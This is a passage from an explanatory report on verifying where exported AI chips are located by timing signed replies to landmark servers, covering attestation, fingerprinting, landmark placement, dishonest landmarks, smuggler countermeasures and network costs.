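That result gives a cheater at most a one per cent chance of passing, but the limit holds only if the cheater repeats the same attack independently in every round and has limited access to the function that picks the measurement. The margin was also small, as the device had to detect at least 19.86 per cent of its photons and detected 19.96 per cent. Kon and colleagues expect better hardware to bring the time below a second.

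Export controls have been mentioned as a possible use of the quantum method, but it is a poor fit for AI chips for now. The device needs a photon source and detectors that can switch settings within nanoseconds. Internet routers read and resend data, which would destroy a qubit, so each site would need its own optical link to a landmark. The protocol would also show only that somebody was operating quantum equipment at the site. Tying that equipment to a particular AI chip would again require assuming that the owner can't separate or copy the hardware, which the quantum method was supposed to avoid.

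### What internet routes do to the guarantee

In a direct radio exchange, the signal takes a nearly straight path at nearly the speed of light, so an honest device's measured distance is close to its true distance, and a much longer measurement is suspicious. Over the internet, an honest reply may take two or three times as long as it would in the ideal case, so the checker has to accept delays that long.

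Suppose a declared site is 200 km from a landmark and its RTT is 4.2 milliseconds, or 2.1 times what straight fibre would need, which is about the typical ratio. A chip with a perfectly straight fibre line could reply just as quickly from 420 km away, and one with a link at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum could do so from 630 km away. Timing therefore still guarantees that the chip is within 630 km of the landmark, but the checker cannot tell the declared site from anywhere else within that distance.

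The triangle argument weakens in the same way, because the slack now acts as the tolerance. In the worked example, the looser fibre limits made the feasible region more than fifty times as large. Čapkun and Hubaux needed a tolerance of only a few metres.

*CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) describes a version of the triangle test that copes with this. It surrounds the claimed location with three landmarks and estimates the delay on all six links among the landmarks and the device, using the faster direction on each link. It then treats the delays as the sides of triangles. The areas of the three small triangles that the device forms with pairs of landmarks should add up to the area of the landmarks' own triangle if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside. The test also fails if the device seems farther from a landmark than the other landmarks are. CPV repeats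 the measurement many times and accepts the claim if enough rounds pass.

Because the method compares delays with each other and doesn't convert them to kilometres, congestion that slows all six links equally doesn't change the result. In experiments with computers in the United States and Canada, the method rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97 per cent) from devices more than 200 km from their claimed locations.

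It can't confirm small areas, though. The smallest triangle that worked covered roughly 500,000 km², about the area of a circle with a radius of 400 km. The triangle has to fit inside the permitted territory, and South Korea covers only about 100,000 km². The 97 per cent success rate was achieved with settings tuned on computers in known places, so an owner with an unusually fast connection might do better than the false claimants in the experiment.

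Relays and private links weaken these tests in proportion to the slack. The outline describes such attacks as possible but demanding, and likely to leave traces that other checks could find, such as an unexpected network path. IAPS thinks delay-based checks would deter most cheaters, but that moderately or highly capable ones could still manipulate them. It adds that a central chip register would probably make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state groups. That may be too hopeful for the largest smuggling operations. A shipment of 10,000 chips can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so smugglers may be willing to pay for a private line.

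### When some of the landmarks are dishonest

Everything so far depends on honest landmarks. A cheating owner can only lengthen the time that an honest landmark measures. But if someone bribes a landmark's operator or breaks into the landmark, it can report any time, even an impossibly short one. If one fast reply is enough to clear a chip, one dishonest landmark could clear any chip, wherever it is. To tolerate f dishonest landmarks, the checker would have to require fast replies at f + 1 or more landmarks, each fast enough on its own to rule out the forbidden country.

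BFT-PoLoc, a blockchain location scheme by Sheng and colleagues, has this kind of tolerance. It assumes that fewer than a set fraction of the landmarks are dishonest, and that those landmarks may lie about both their positions and their measurements. For each direction from the claimed location, every landmark's measurement gives a limit on how far away the target could be. The scheme discards as many of the smallest limits as there are landmarks that might be lying, then uses the next smallest. It repeats this for all directions and reports the largest result.

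Suppose there are ten landmarks, of which at most two are dishonest, and the three smallest limits in one direction are 10, 40 and 120 km. The checker discards the first two and uses 120 km. At least one of these three limits came from an honest landmark, and an honest limit is never too small, so the target is no more than 120 km away in that direction. If a landmark sends no result, the checker treats its limit as zero, which uses up one of the discards.

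This protection reduces precision, especially when there are few landmarks nearby. A checker who had to allow for one dishonest probe could not have relied on the 79 km circle around the B200, because it came from a single probe. Alpay and Alpay discarded one probe only because its reading was physically impossible, and a careful liar could avoid that test by reporting a believable reading.

Sheng and colleagues also assume that the dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. But the scheme uses only landmarks within a certain distance of the claimed location, so if one company or government controlled most of the landmarks around a city, the share of dishonest landmarks there could be far higher than in the network as a whole. The outline suggests running landmarks across many providers and regions, in protected software environments that can prove what code they are running. These environments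 make the measurements harder to alter, but they don't prove where a landmark is.

Dishonest landmarks can also spoil the calibration, which relies on measurements between landmarks. A landmark that claims to be farther away than it is makes the network look faster, which loosens everyone's limits. Sheng and colleagues therefore leave out the measurements with the highest ratio of distance to delay. In their model, this keeps the calibration at least 95 per cent accurate as long as most landmarks are honest. But a genuinely fast connection looks the same as this kind of lie, and leaving it out makes the calibrated limits too small for anyone who has such a connection, including a smuggler with a private line.

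## How is the reply tied to one particular chip?

The timing of a reply shows where a secret key is, so a location check works only if that key is in one AI chip and nowhere else. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already contain such a key, added for confidential computing, which lets cloud customers confirm that a GPU is genuine and unmodified before sending it private data. A location check could use the same key, but the GPU would have to reply much faster than confidential computing requires.

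### What the chip signs

Nvidia publishes few details of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into fuses in the GPU. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs its internal processors) to produce an attestation key. The GPU uses the device identity key to certify the attestation key, and the attestation key to sign the reports.

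1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents the reuse of old replies.
2. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 records. Each record holds a hash, a short code that changes if the measured firmware or setting changes.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so the owner can't supply a fake one, and checks online that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of the others.
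4. The verifier compares the 64 records with Nvidia's list of correct values.

The certificates show which GPU signed the reply, and the 64 records would reveal firmware altered to misuse the key. The attestation key depends on the firmware and can change with an update, so a landmark should recognise a chip by its device identity certificate.

### Which chips can do this

| Generation | Examples | Signed reports |
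|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | No |
| Ampere | A100 | Proof of concept only |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes, by the same process as Hopper for a single GPU |
| Vera Rubin | Blackwell's successor | Yes |

The Ampere entry comes from an answer in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Nvidia's *GPU Evidence* describes software that collects reports from Hopper and later GPUs, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the process didn't change from Hopper to Blackwell. However, Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so a check that relied on this service would miss the H100s and H200s already in use.

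It also matters whether the GPU has to run in confidential mode, because this mode encrypts its traffic with the host and can slow it down. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured a throughput penalty of 35 to 63 per cent on an H200 running a small language model. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a penalty of only 1 to 7.5 per cent on the newer B300 with a much larger model. Operators would resist either slowdown if the only benefit were an occasional location check. Nvidia's current attestation software also supports reports outside confidential mode, which would avoid the slowdown.

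### One message through the server

A GPU has no internet connection of its own. It sits in a server whose host processor, an ordinary CPU, runs the operating system and handles network traffic. A challenge from a landmark would therefore take this route:

1. The challenge reaches the server's network card, which passes it to a program on the host processor.
2. The program calls Nvidia's management library, which forwards the request to the GPU driver, the part of the operating system that controls the GPU.
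3. The driver sends the request to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between the host and its add-on hardware.
4. The GPU's security hardware signs a report containing the nonce.
5. The driver retrieves the report, and the program sends it back to the landmark through the network card.

The owner controls everything outside the GPU, including the driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a developer reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they modified the driver. According to the answer, the GPU signs the measurements and the driver only retrieves them, so GPU attestation doesn't check the driver.

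This gap is serious when protecting private data, but less so for a location check. An altered driver can delay a challenge, discard it or forward it to a GPU elsewhere. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur forwards the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. The returned signature is genuine, but the detour adds about 25 milliseconds in fibre, and at least 17 at the speed of light in vacuum. A landmark can detect the added delay if the rest of the reply is fast enough.

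The private key must stay inside the GPU and the nonce must be unpredictable, or the host could answer without the GPU. The landmark must also check that the certificate belongs to the chip it is verifying. Otherwise, one GPU in Malaysia could answer for a hundred that had been moved to China.

A copied key would defeat these safeguards, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Nvidia's protections don't cover an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the circuits, according to Gu and colleagues. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract a key this way. Every GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to do this 10,000 times. A software flaw that leaked keys would be far more dangerous, because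 the smuggler could easily repeat the attack.

### What signing costs in distance

Each millisecond the chip spends on its reply adds 100 km to the radius of the fibre limit, unless the landmark can safely subtract that time. In the IAPS example, a chip in Tokyo was found to be at most 933 km from a landmark in Osaka. This ruled out China, whose nearest corner, by the borders with Russia and North Korea, is roughly 960 km from Osaka. One extra millisecond would increase the radius to 1,033 km and make the result inconclusive.

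Published attestation times are much longer than that:

| Operation | Time | Added to the fibre limit |
|---|---|---|
| One signed report from an AMD server processor | 4.4 ms | 440 km |
| The last of ten simultaneous requests to that processor | 44 ms | 4,400 km |
| Full attestation of an H200 and its Intel host | 1,161 ms | 116,000 km |
| Full attestation of an Nvidia GPU and its AMD host | 8,300 ms | 830,000 km |

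A landmark could not usefully narrow down the chip's location by timing either full attestation. The longest attestation time would be consistent with a chip twice as far away as the Moon.

These figures overstate the signing time because they cover a full attestation. Schambach and colleagues measured the H200 over 100 runs and also counted the time to collect evidence from the host processor, check it and return the verdict. All of this ran on one machine, so their figure includes no internet delay. The 8.3-second average from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) includes the time to contact an attestation service. A landmark could stop its clock when the signed reply arrived and check it afterwards.

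There appears to be no published figure for how long an H100 or B200 takes just to sign a nonce, which is the number a checker most needs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) shows that security hardware in a server can produce a signed report in a few milliseconds, but that result is for an AMD CPU and gives little evidence of how fast an Nvidia GPU would be. It also shows that simultaneous requests can queue, so a landmark should avoid challenging every chip in a server at once.

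Subtracting a typical attestation time from the measured delay wouldn't solve the problem, because the H200 times had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. That is longer than the 25-millisecond detour from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, so the delay from forwarding a challenge could look like an ordinary slow attestation. Nvidia had little reason to make attestation fast or consistent, since it describes the process as typically happening once, when a job starts.

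### Keeping the signature out of the timed exchange

The best remedy comes from distance bounding. The GPU would commit to a secret random number beforehand, combine it with the landmark's number during the timed exchange, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. Because the signing would not be timed, even a signature that took a second would not increase the distance limit.

The timed messages would still pass through the host, but the host wouldn't know the GPU's secret number and so couldn't answer early. Nvidia's existing encrypted connection between the driver and the GPU wouldn't be suitable. Gu and colleagues found that the driver negotiates its keys with the GPU, so an owner who controlled the driver could use those keys to calculate the reply on the host. The secret number would have to stay inside the GPU's security hardware, which would probably require new firmware.

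A simpler firmware change would let the GPU sign the nonce alone during the timed exchange and send the 64 measurements later. The distance limit would still include the signing time, but not the time to assemble a full report. If signing took 2 milliseconds, for example, it would add 200 km to the limit, which might be acceptable for a chip in Brazil but not for one in Seoul.

Only Nvidia could make either change, because the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Gu and colleagues found that some of the H100's firmware arrives with the driver and loads at startup, so an ordinary software update might be enough for chips already in use. It is less clear whether this would work for the processor that holds the signing key. Owners could refuse the update, but the signed measurements would show which version they were running. If Nvidia has to write new firmware anyway, signing after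 the clock stops is the better choice, because it removes the signing time from the measured delay completely.

Future chips could instead include a separate secure processor. Petrie and colleagues call their version a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure would hold both. All traffic would pass through this processor, so it could answer a landmark without waiting for the driver or the GPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests making it a separate small chip in the same package or part of an existing chip.

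The wiring inside a server is too short to affect the distance limit, so moving the processor closer to the network port would save time only by avoiding slow software. The more important benefit is physical security, because opening the enclosure would erase the key. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that location checks need only a device that can reliably prove its identity, so the full design is more than the task requires. The design also can't help with chips that companies have already bought.

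FlexHEG could make location checks more private, though. The device could contact the landmark, time the reply itself and report only that it was in a permitted area. It could also deliberately delay its replies to a landmark, so that they proved little more than that it was in the right country. If the device does the timing, the owner must not be able to slow its clock.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which a chip stops working normally if it can't confirm its location. Whoever ran the landmarks could then disable a chip by refusing to answer its requests. Anonymous requests would make it harder to single out one owner, and if chips accepted landmarks run by several governments, no government could disable them on its own.

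Some servers have other secure components that could reply to a landmark. Nvidia describes separate attestation hardware for a server's management controller, host processor and network switches. A management controller often has its own network port, so it could reply without going through the host. But timing would then locate only the controller, and the owner could remove the GPUs and leave the controller in place.

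### Recognising a chip without its key

Since a determined owner might extract a key, some researchers want to identify chips by tiny physical differences from manufacturing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel have a GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip, and the record of many races serves as the fingerprint.

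A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and send again. Each challenge therefore includes a number, called a seed, that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the test with many seeds and store the results. A landmark would later choose one of these seeds that had not yet been used in a challenge and compare the chip's answer with the stored one.

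Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. They stored eight of each set of ten runs as the record and compared the other two against it. The closest stored fingerprint came from the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, that match was right every time.

That is a good result for chips of the same model, but choosing the best match among 24 is easier than checking one chip among hundreds of thousands. The test also doesn't show how often an unregistered GPU would pass as a registered one, because the method always picks the closest match. Tee and Happel say further tests must show that fingerprints survive ageing, transport, power cycling and temperature changes. They also haven't ruled out that an owner could simulate a chip well enough to fake its answers.

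Registration would also take the manufacturer about two hours and twenty minutes per chip for each year of daily checks. A year of checks would need 365 unused seeds, each with eight stored runs if registration followed the test, and each run lasts about 2.9 seconds.

Alpay and Alpay fingerprint the chips they locate differently, by measuring how long each processing unit takes to reach fixed locations in memory and combining the times into a map of the chip. On an RTX 5090, a gaming card, they repeated this 358 times over six hours at full load. The times for each processing unit typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average delay.

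They then compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. Their method assigned every processing unit to the correct card, even after they removed differences in overall speed. But the two cards are different products with different numbers of processing units, so the test doesn't show that the method can tell two B200s apart. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier studies for that claim. Their maps of an H200, a B200 and a V100 showed clearly different memory layouts, which could reveal that someone had substituted a cheaper model for an expensive one.

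Alpay and Alpay argue that the map prevents a nearby computer from answering for a distant GPU, because the computer would have a different map. This defense works against a host that can't tamper with the measurement, but an owner with full control of the machine could record the GPU's map once and have the nearby computer send the copy. Because the map is stable, the copy would stay close to the correct answer. Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent this kind of replay.

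Seeds don't stop the owner from forwarding a challenge to the real GPU in another country. Because the test takes 2.9 seconds, a small speedup could hide the extra travel time. Running the test 7 per cent faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, would save about 200 milliseconds, enough for a round trip through straight fibre to anywhere on Earth. A saving of less than 1 per cent would hide the detour between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen.

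Running the fingerprint test after a fast exchange wouldn't help by itself, because a computer near the landmark could handle the fast part and the distant GPU could supply the fingerprint a few seconds later. To replace the key, the fingerprint test would have to finish within a few milliseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than it does now.

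## How many landmarks are needed, where, and at what cost?

To show that a chip is outside forbidden territory, a landmark must be close enough to the chip to get a short RTT and far enough from the territory for that RTT to rule it out, however quickly the chip signs its reply. These two distances largely determine how many landmarks a checker needs. Published estimates range from a few dozen to 500 landmarks, and from under $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year.

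### The placement rule

Let B be the distance from a landmark to the nearest forbidden territory, and L the distance limit that the landmark calculates from the chip's reply. The chip is somewhere inside a circle of radius L around the landmark. The circle contains no forbidden territory if

L < B

One landmark that meets this condition is enough to clear the chip, provided the landmark is honest.

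B has to be measured from the landmark, because the landmark is the centre of the circle. IAPS words its version of the rule as the distance from "a given geographic location" to a restricted one, which could be read as the distance from the chip's site. Tokyo is about 1,090 km from China, and Osaka is about 130 km closer. A checker who used a landmark in Osaka to verify a chip in Tokyo, but measured B from Tokyo, would overestimate the margin by about 130 km.

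The limit depends on the chip's distance from the landmark. In the earlier model, L = kD + e, where D is that distance, k is how many times longer the route takes than straight fibre would, and e is the fixed overhead converted to kilometres. If the chip is 10 km away, the route takes twice as long as straight fibre, and the overhead is 0.3 milliseconds, or 30 km, then the limit is 2 × 10 + 30 = 50 km, so the landmark must be more than 50 km from the border. If the limit is calculated using the speed of light in vacuum instead of in fibre, the same RTT gives 75 km.

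Rearranging the formula gives a landmark's reach, which is the greatest distance at which it can still clear a chip:

D < (B − e) / k

With the same values for k and e, three landmarks in Asia would have very different reaches.

| Landmark | Distance to China | Reach at fibre speed | Reach at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,975 km | 970 km | 640 km |
| Osaka | 957 km | 460 km | 300 km |
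| Taipei | 170 km | 70 km | 40 km |

(The Singapore distance is to Hainan. It leaves out the reefs China occupies in the South China Sea, which are unlikely places for an AI cluster.)

At fibre speed, the Singapore landmark could clear chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away, and in Jakarta, about 900 km away. The Taipei landmark could barely cover the city and its surroundings.

A landmark can also be farther from the chips if it is on their inland side. For a data centre 100 km from a border, the landmark can be up to 70 km away if it is farther inland, but only 23 km away if it is between the data centre and the border. The best place for a landmark is still right beside the chips, because each extra kilometre inland adds one kilometre to B and two to L.

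### The Osaka example on a map

In IAPS's two cases, the upper limit on the chip's distance from the Osaka landmark is 933 km for the chip in Tokyo and 4,848 km for the chip in Shanghai. The nearest part of China, where it borders Russia and North Korea, is about 957 km from Osaka. The Tokyo chip's limit is smaller than that, which rules out China. The Shanghai chip's limit is about five times as large, so the result is inconclusive.

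The margin in the Tokyo case is only 24 km. The table shows what the same RTT of 9.33 milliseconds allows at other speeds.

| Assumed signal path | Radius around Osaka | Nearest corner of China (957 km) | Shanghai (about 1,360 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, rounded down as in IAPS | 933 km | Outside | Outside |
| Ordinary fibre | 952 km | Outside by 5 km | Outside |
| Hollow-core fibre | about 1,360 km | Inside | On the edge |
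| Vacuum | 1,400 km | Inside | Inside |

A margin of 5 km is smaller than Osaka, so the result could depend on where in the city the landmark is. All four circles also include part of Russia, because the coast near Nakhodka is about 910 km from Osaka. Elsewhere, IAPS counts Russia as a restricted country, but in this example it discusses only China and North Korea.

The clearance is more trustworthy for Shanghai than for China as a whole. A straight ordinary fibre from Shanghai to Osaka would have an RTT of at least 13.3 milliseconds, well above 9.33 milliseconds. To match the Tokyo chip's RTT from Shanghai, a smuggler would need an equally straight hollow-core cable under the East China Sea, or a radio or laser link with almost no detours or equipment delay. From the north-eastern corner of China, a fairly direct hollow-core line would be enough, but it would have to cross Russian or North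 Korean territory and then the Sea of Japan. A smuggler is unlikely to use either kind of link to hide chips.

IAPS's ping times are averages, so using the fastest reply instead would improve the margin a little. A second landmark, in Tokyo, would improve it far more. If it were 10 km from the chip, the limit on the chip's distance from it would be about 50 km at the speed of light in fibre, or 75 km at the speed of light in vacuum. Every forbidden country is much farther away.

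### Easy and hard places

How easily a site can be cleared depends mainly on its distance from the nearest forbidden territory. The next table gives the greatest distance a landmark could be from each site. It assumes the same route length and overhead as before, and the least favourable landmark position, which is between the site and the border.

| Site | Territory to rule out | Distance | Landmark within, at fibre speed | Landmark within, at vacuum speed |
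|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | China | 1,960 km | 640 km | 480 km |
| Tokyo | China | 1,090 km | 350 km | 260 km |
| Seoul | China | 380 km | 115 km | 85 km |
| Taipei | China | 170 km | 47 km | 31 km |
| Gdansk | Russia | 65 km | 12 km | 5 km |
| Seoul | North Korea | 40 km | 3 km | Impossible |

Johor is easy to cover because it is just across the strait from Singapore, so even a mediocre connection to a landmark in Singapore would do. But timing couldn't show that the chip is still in Malaysia, because Johor Bahru is only about a kilometre from Singapore.

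Taiwan is harder because Taipei is about 170 km from the Chinese coast. A landmark in the city could accept an RTT of at most 1.7 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 1.1 milliseconds at vacuum speed. A well-connected data centre could meet either limit. But if its internet provider exchanged traffic with the landmark's provider in Tokyo, the detour of more than 4,000 km each way would make clearance impossible.

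How hard it is to verify a site in Seoul depends on which countries are forbidden. IAPS measures from Seoul to the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 km away, but the tip of the Shandong peninsula is only about 380 km away. Even at that distance, a few landmarks in the Seoul area could comfortably rule out China. North Korea is about 40 km from the city centre, so ruling it out would require an RTT below 0.4 milliseconds, even at fibre speed. A checker could reasonably decide that a large cluster in North Korea with an excellent internet connection is implausible, as IAPS does for Osaka. Seoul would then be a moderately hard site instead of the hardest in the table.

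Kaliningrad can't be dismissed in the same way, since it is a Russian city with ordinary infrastructure. IAPS puts it about 100 km from Gdansk, but the border is only about 65 km away along a narrow sandspit. To rule out a chip across the border, a landmark in central Gdansk would need to measure an RTT below 0.65 milliseconds.

The measurements published so far would not meet that requirement. The round trip between neighbouring data centres in Paris took 0.668 milliseconds, and the best result for the B200 was 0.79 milliseconds. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Tech Times report for CSET's accuracy figure of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That best case would be enough for Gdansk and just enough for Seoul.

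The implementation outline that builds on the IAPS study recommends especially dense landmarks near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. Denser landmarks reduce D by bringing a landmark closer to each chip, but they don't reduce the overhead, e. Even with a landmark next door, the overhead must correspond to less than the distance from the site to the border. If it doesn't, more landmarks won't help, and the remedy is a direct cable between the landmark and the data centre, faster signing, or a different kind of check.

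If a checker accepts slower replies to accommodate honest sites near a border, a chip on the other side can pass by using a private line. IAPS estimates that leasing a strand of dark fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost about $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Light needs about 1.2 milliseconds for the round trip through roughly 125 km of glass, so a chip in Kaliningrad using this line would fail a threshold of 0.65 milliseconds. It would pass if the checker raised the threshold to 2 milliseconds to accept slower data centres in Gdansk.

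*The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, from the think tank R Street Institute, makes the related objection that smugglers could put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. Under the placement rule, the result for such a chip would stay inconclusive. The objection holds only if the authorities stop following up inconclusive results in that area, which they might do if most of the honest data centres there also produced them.

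### Covering data centres, not the whole map

Landmarks need to cover only part of the permitted world. IAPS suggests considering which areas are likely to host a large AI cluster, which needs a great deal of electricity, cooling and a good network connection. Deserts and open ocean can be left out. Forbidden countries can be left out too, because an owner there could delay replies to any nearby landmark.

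A checker could plan the network as follows.

1. List the data centres, existing and planned, that could hold a significant number of controlled chips.
2. List possible places for landmarks, and find the distance B from each to the nearest forbidden territory.
3. Measure the shortest RTT between each possible landmark and each data centre, or a test machine close to it, and convert it to a limit L.
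4. Count a data centre as covered by every landmark for which L is smaller than B.
5. Choose the smallest set of landmarks that covers all the data centres.

The last step is a set-cover problem. Finding the smallest set of landmarks can take a long time when the lists are huge, but repeatedly adding the landmark that covers the most data centres not yet covered usually gets close. With a few hundred sites, ordinary optimisation software could probably find the smallest set.

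For example, accelerators might be in seven cities: Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Osaka, Tokyo, Taipei and Kaohsiung. If routes again take twice as long as straight fibre, plus 0.3 milliseconds, four landmarks are enough to rule out China at fibre speed. One in Singapore covers Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, one in Osaka covers Osaka and Tokyo, and Taipei and Kaohsiung need one each. At vacuum speed, Jakarta and Tokyo also need their own landmarks, which brings the total to six.

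The increase is larger where landmarks have to cover a wide area. Assuming that signals travel at vacuum speed instead of fibre speed cuts each landmark's reach by at least a third, so each one covers less than half the area. A checker who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on the type of cable would then need more than twice as many landmarks.

Measured delays are important when choosing landmark locations because distance on a map can be a poor guide to network delay. IAPS recommends surveying ping times before choosing locations. According to the outline, providers in less developed regions may route domestic traffic through other countries. Routes also change, so landmarks that cover every site now may no longer do so a few months later.

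For that reason, and because servers break down, each site should have at least two landmarks that can clear it, preferably with different network providers. In the seven-city example, this would roughly double the totals to eight landmarks at fibre speed and twelve at vacuum speed. Protecting against dishonest landmarks would require more.

### Why the counts differ

IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks at most would be enough for the whole world. It expects North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe to need only several each, because they are far from the restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, a landmark might cover only one large city or a small region. Under the placement rule, a landmark in São Paulo could show that chips across most of Brazil are not in China, even over very indirect network routes, but one in Taipei can't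 do the same for chips in Kaohsiung.

IAPS says its count comes from "initial investigations" and doesn't publish a list of sites or delays. Its examples also use the fibre speed. Several dozen landmarks is a plausible minimum for a first system that rules out forbidden countries but has few spare landmarks and doesn't try to cover the hardest borders.

The outline cites much larger numbers from research on locating internet hosts. VerLoc (Kohls and Diaz) used 80 landmarks to locate hosts to within 100 km in Europe, and Sheng and colleagues used 450 in the United States. These tests aimed to locate a host within a continent. Showing that a data centre in Chicago is not in China is far easier, and a checker who copied the US experiment would put hundreds of servers in one of the places where they are least needed.

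CSET gives a range of 39 to 500 landmark servers, according to the R Street Institute. The low end is close to IAPS's figure of several dozen, and the high end is close to the number in the US experiment. A worldwide network could also need several hundred if it had spare landmarks and denser coverage near borders, and assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. About forty landmarks could give a useful answer for most places where location is easy to verify. Hundreds make sense only if the authorities want backups everywhere, tighter limits near borders, or to check the declared site as well as the country.

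### What the network would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In its "extremely tentative" calculation, each server costs $1,500 to $3,000 initially, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. If a server lasts three years, the total averages $2,500 to $7,500 a year.

Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network, plus under $1 million to develop the firmware. They attribute both figures to the IAPS study, but that study gives no annual range, and its $1 million covers the whole system. They don't break the range down, but it would fit 100 to 500 landmarks at $25,000 a year each, which is at least three times IAPS's cost per server.

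The table shows how the number of landmarks and the price of each one combine.

| Landmarks | Yearly cost at IAPS's prices | Yearly cost at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | $0.1 million to $0.3 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $0.25 million to $0.75 million | $2.5 million |
| 500 | $1.25 million to $3.75 million | $12.5 million |

The highest figure in the table is more than a hundred times the lowest, but the two are for different systems. IAPS's prices cover a basic server and the space it occupies, with little or nothing for engineers, security monitoring, software updates or site visits. A single engineer's salary could exceed the yearly cost of the smallest network. The higher price leaves more room for such costs, so it is probably the better guide to what a government would pay for a system it meant to rely on.

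CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even $12.5 million a year would be less than 3 per cent of the $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS in 2027. Avellar and Grunewald, who propose that chip manufacturers set up the network, consider the cost low compared with the manufacturers' profit margins.

Whether the money would be well spent depends on how many diverted chips the system finds. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If a $12.5 million network helped investigators find 1 per cent of a year's smuggled chips, it would cost about $5,600 per chip found, well below the price of the chip. At 0.1 per cent, the cost would be about $56,000 per chip, which is harder to justify unless the discovery also exposed a smuggling ring or deterred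 other smugglers.

The main alternative is physical inspection. Jacob Feldgoise, one of CSET's researchers, told Tavenner that they had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost and the expected number of diverted chips detected in each. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario.

This result strongly favors timing. Most of a landmark's cost is fixed, so checking a million chips costs little more than checking a thousand, while inspectors have to travel to every site. CSET expects the advantage to grow as companies deploy more chips. But the simulations depend on assumptions about how smugglers behave, and nobody has data on how many would disable the check or get around it. A realistic budget also has to pay for inspectors to follow up the leads that timing produces.

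The server estimates all leave out the cost to chip owners, who may have to change firewalls, install updates and explain slow replies. A register of each chip's expected location would be another expense.

### Renting servers or owning them

The cheapest way to start is to rent small servers from cloud companies and use them as landmarks. Cloud and content-delivery companies already operate in most large cities, so a checker could have dozens of landmarks running within days and drop any in poor locations.

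Renting servers can lengthen the RTT in two ways. Large cloud companies often carry traffic over their own private networks, and a message may enter that network far from the server. The outline therefore recommends data centres with direct connections to internet providers, especially the providers that the chip owners use. A rented virtual server also shares its hardware with other customers, whose activity can delay its replies. A longer RTT makes the circle larger, but the chip is still inside it.

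An error in the landmark's position is more dangerous. A cloud company may identify only a server's region, not its building, and Izhikevich and colleagues found that probes in hosting companies' networks were unusually likely to be misplaced. An error of 50 km would hardly matter in Singapore, but in Taipei, a landmark the checker believes to be 170 km from China could really be 120 km away. The checker, using a limit of 150 km, would then clear a chip that might be on the Chinese coast.

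In the more secure option IAPS describes, the operator installs its own standard servers in data centres, restricts them to the few programs a landmark needs, and locks them in caged racks. Staff can record each server's exact position and choose its network connections, but the operator has to arrange hosting in many countries and send someone when a machine fails.

Security is the strongest reason to own at least some of the landmarks. The R Street Institute warns that the network would give attackers new targets, and that they could flood landmarks with traffic or manipulate delays. Flooding a landmark can make it slow or unavailable, but it can't make a distant chip look close. According to the outline, most such attacks should last only hours, so the checker could repeat the measurement later or use another landmark. Taking control of a landmark is far worse, because the attacker could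 then clear chips that are in China.

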